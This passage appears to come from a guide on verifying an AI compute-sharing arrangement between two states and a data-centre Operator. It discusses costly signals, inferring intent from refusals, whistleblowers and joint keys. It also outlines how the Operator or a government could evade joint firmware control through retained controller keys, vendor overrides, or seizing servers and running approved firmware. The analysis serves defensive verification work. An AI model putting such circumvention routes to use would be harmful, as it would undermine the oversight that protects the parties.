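B can still learn something about a party's intent from what it does, especially when a party with bad intentions would lose a lot by doing the same. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to argue that states can make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands.

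*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two types of costly signal. A leader who ties hands creates a penalty for breaking a commitment later, such as public anger at home. A leader who sinks costs spends resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledges that this logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. His model is about threats and commitments between states, so it applies to a data centre only by analogy.

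If the Operator agreed to put the controllers under the funders' joint keys, it would incur some sunk costs in staff time and interrupted work. A public promise would also tie its hands, because customers might leave if it were caught breaking the promise. Handing over the locking key would go further than either, because it would remove the power itself.

A costly signal is informative only if a hostile party would be less willing to send it. Suppose secret work for A would earn the Operator $20 million, and B has a 50% chance of detecting it. With a contractual penalty of $5 million, the expected cost of cheating is only $2.5 million, so a hostile Operator would sign as readily as an honest one. To deter an Operator that cares only about money, the penalty has to satisfy:

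penalty × chance of detection > gain from cheating

Here the penalty has to exceed $40 million. A hostile Operator would then either refuse to sign, or sign and abandon its plan.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two further types by separating when a party pays from whether the cost depends on what it does later. In the facility, the four might look like this:

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
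|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk: the Operator buys new controllers that support joint keys | Reducible: the Operator pays a deposit and gets part of it back after each year without a violation |
| Paid later | Instalment: the Operator commits to paying for yearly inspections | Tied hands: the Operator pays a penalty if inspectors find an unapproved key |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. That makes the deposit attractive to the funders. But the experiments measured what observers believed, so they don't show that a party willing to pay a deposit is more honest.

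Observers also disagree about the same signal. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs influenced the members' judgements of a country's resolve, but the credibility they gave these signals varied with their views on foreign policy. Officials in A and B could read the same contract and disagree about whether the Operator is sincere. The assessor should therefore record what the signal cost and what a hostile party would have lost by sending it, because both sides can check these.

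By that test, the Operator's agreement to joint keys on the accelerators is weak evidence of good intentions. The Operator gave up one route to the machines but kept another through the management controllers, so a hostile Operator would have lost little by agreeing.

Conduct that seems to count against a party also needs testing against ordinary explanations:

| Conduct | What it may suggest | Another explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
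|---|---|---|---|
| The Operator accepts joint keys | It doesn't plan to act alone | It has another route, or accepted only to win the contract | Whether it also gives up the other routes |
| A refuses to show its storage records | It is hiding unlogged work | Secrecy: the records would expose a confidential project | Whether it accepts a test that reveals only "yes" or "no" |
| The Operator refuses to replace the controllers' keys | It wants to keep a way in | Cost: technicians would have to interrupt work on 1,000 servers | Whether it still refuses if the funders pay and choose a maintenance day |
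| The Vendor doesn't disclose an active override | It wants to be able to use the override unnoticed | Incompetence: the sales staff never asked the engineers | Whether other customers' devices have the same setting, and who knew about it |

After either refusal, the assessor removes the innocent reason for it and asks again. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that the Operator is hostile. If 30% of honest operators and 60% of hostile ones would refuse an expensive, intrusive check, a refusal raises that chance only to 18%. If the check is free and reveals almost nothing, perhaps 5% of honest operators and 50% of hostile ones would still refuse, and a refusal raises it to 53%. If the contract makes refusal a violation, B can act without determining the Operator's intent.

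Concealment is usually stronger evidence of intent than possession, because an honest party has less reason to conceal. But if the Vendor states in writing that its accelerators have no override, and the laboratory then finds an active one, the person who signed the statement may have been mistaken rather than lying. The override is probably a factory setting if every accelerator of that model has it. If only the funders' 8,000 have it, somebody probably chose it for them, and the assessor should ask who and why.

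### What people and documents can add

People can sometimes explain why someone kept a key, which hardware evidence can't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because these methods have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well they work, but note that they need no new or complex technology. The funders could therefore begin with these methods while repairing the controllers.

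In the dispute about the 25 servers marked as broken in June, the laboratory could question three technicians separately about who reported the faults and what they did next. Technicians who repaired real faults should agree on small details that nobody would think to rehearse. But interviews fail if the technicians can lie convincingly. They can also fail when everybody is honest, because a manager may have given the technicians a false reason for leaving the servers alone, which they would then repeat.

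**Whistleblowers.** A confidential, narrowly defined channel lets an employee report a violation without publishing trade secrets. Its value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person involved in a plan independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% for a plan involving 40 people and 14% for one involving three. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against a large scheme but very little against a small one. A small scheme can still affect many machines, since a single technician can replace the keys on 200 controllers with a script. Any report also needs checking, because the employee who made it may have a grudge or may have misunderstood a legitimate instruction.

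Work orders, emails and budgets are most useful if people wrote them before the dispute began. A work order from the week of installation that reads "keep the locking key for emergency repairs" supports the innocent explanation. A message from A's ministry asking the Operator to retain the key supports the other. But people sometimes write documents to create a convenient record, and a party can choose which ones to hand over. An organisation may also have more than one intention. The engineer may have kept the key for repairs while a director valued it as leverage over B.

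B's intelligence agencies may be able to learn about the Operator's plans without its cooperation. Baker and colleagues consider intelligence gathering more adversarial than the other methods and harder for third parties to verify. An arbitrator can't easily rule on an intercepted call that B refuses to share, and A may suspect that B invented it.

Intelligence about intentions has also been wrong in both directions. In July 1972, a US State Department telegram reported that India had no current plans to develop nuclear weapons, but India exploded a nuclear device less than two years later. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate wrongly judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

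If the assessor comments on intent, the comment should be separate from the graded findings about powers, so that the reader can reject it without doubting those findings. For example, the finding that the Operator can change the controllers' firmware on its own rests on a demonstration, while the claim that the Operator kept this power to help A might rest on one email and a former employee's memory.

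### Why joint control makes intent matter less

If the Operator can't change firmware without both funders' signatures, B doesn't need to know whether the Operator wants to change it and only has to decide whether to sign. This is the best argument for spending money on joint keys instead of on more investigation of motives, because B can check its own signature much more reliably than it can judge an operator's intent.

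Joint control also limits how much B can lose when it misjudges someone. Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when parties gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited. Once the funders jointly control the management controllers, even an entirely hostile Operator can misuse only the 20 servers it may withdraw for repair, or 2% of the total. B might reasonably accept that risk without deciding whether the Operator is trustworthy.

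However, joint control lets each party block the other, and the purpose of a refusal can be just as unclear. B might refuse to sign a firmware update because its laboratory found a flaw, or because it wants concessions from A in another negotiation. An agreed deadline for giving technical reasons would help, though a party that wants to delay can usually find a technical reason.

The protection also fails if enough keyholders act together. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, B must still consider whether A and the third keyholder have a reason to cooperate, such as a shared owner or a large payment. A 2-of-2 scheme protects B from A, but it doesn't protect anyone else from both of them. If A and B have promised a neighbouring state that they won't train military models, their signatures are no evidence that they are keeping it.

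Finally, A's government could seize the building. Its soldiers couldn't install new accelerator firmware without B's signature, but they might manage without it by disconnecting the gate, starting their own operating system on the servers, and running A's jobs on the firmware that both funders had already approved. B could withhold its decryption keys, but that wouldn't protect models already in use. B therefore still has to judge what A's government might do in a crisis, and decide beforehand which models and data it can risk keeping in A's country.
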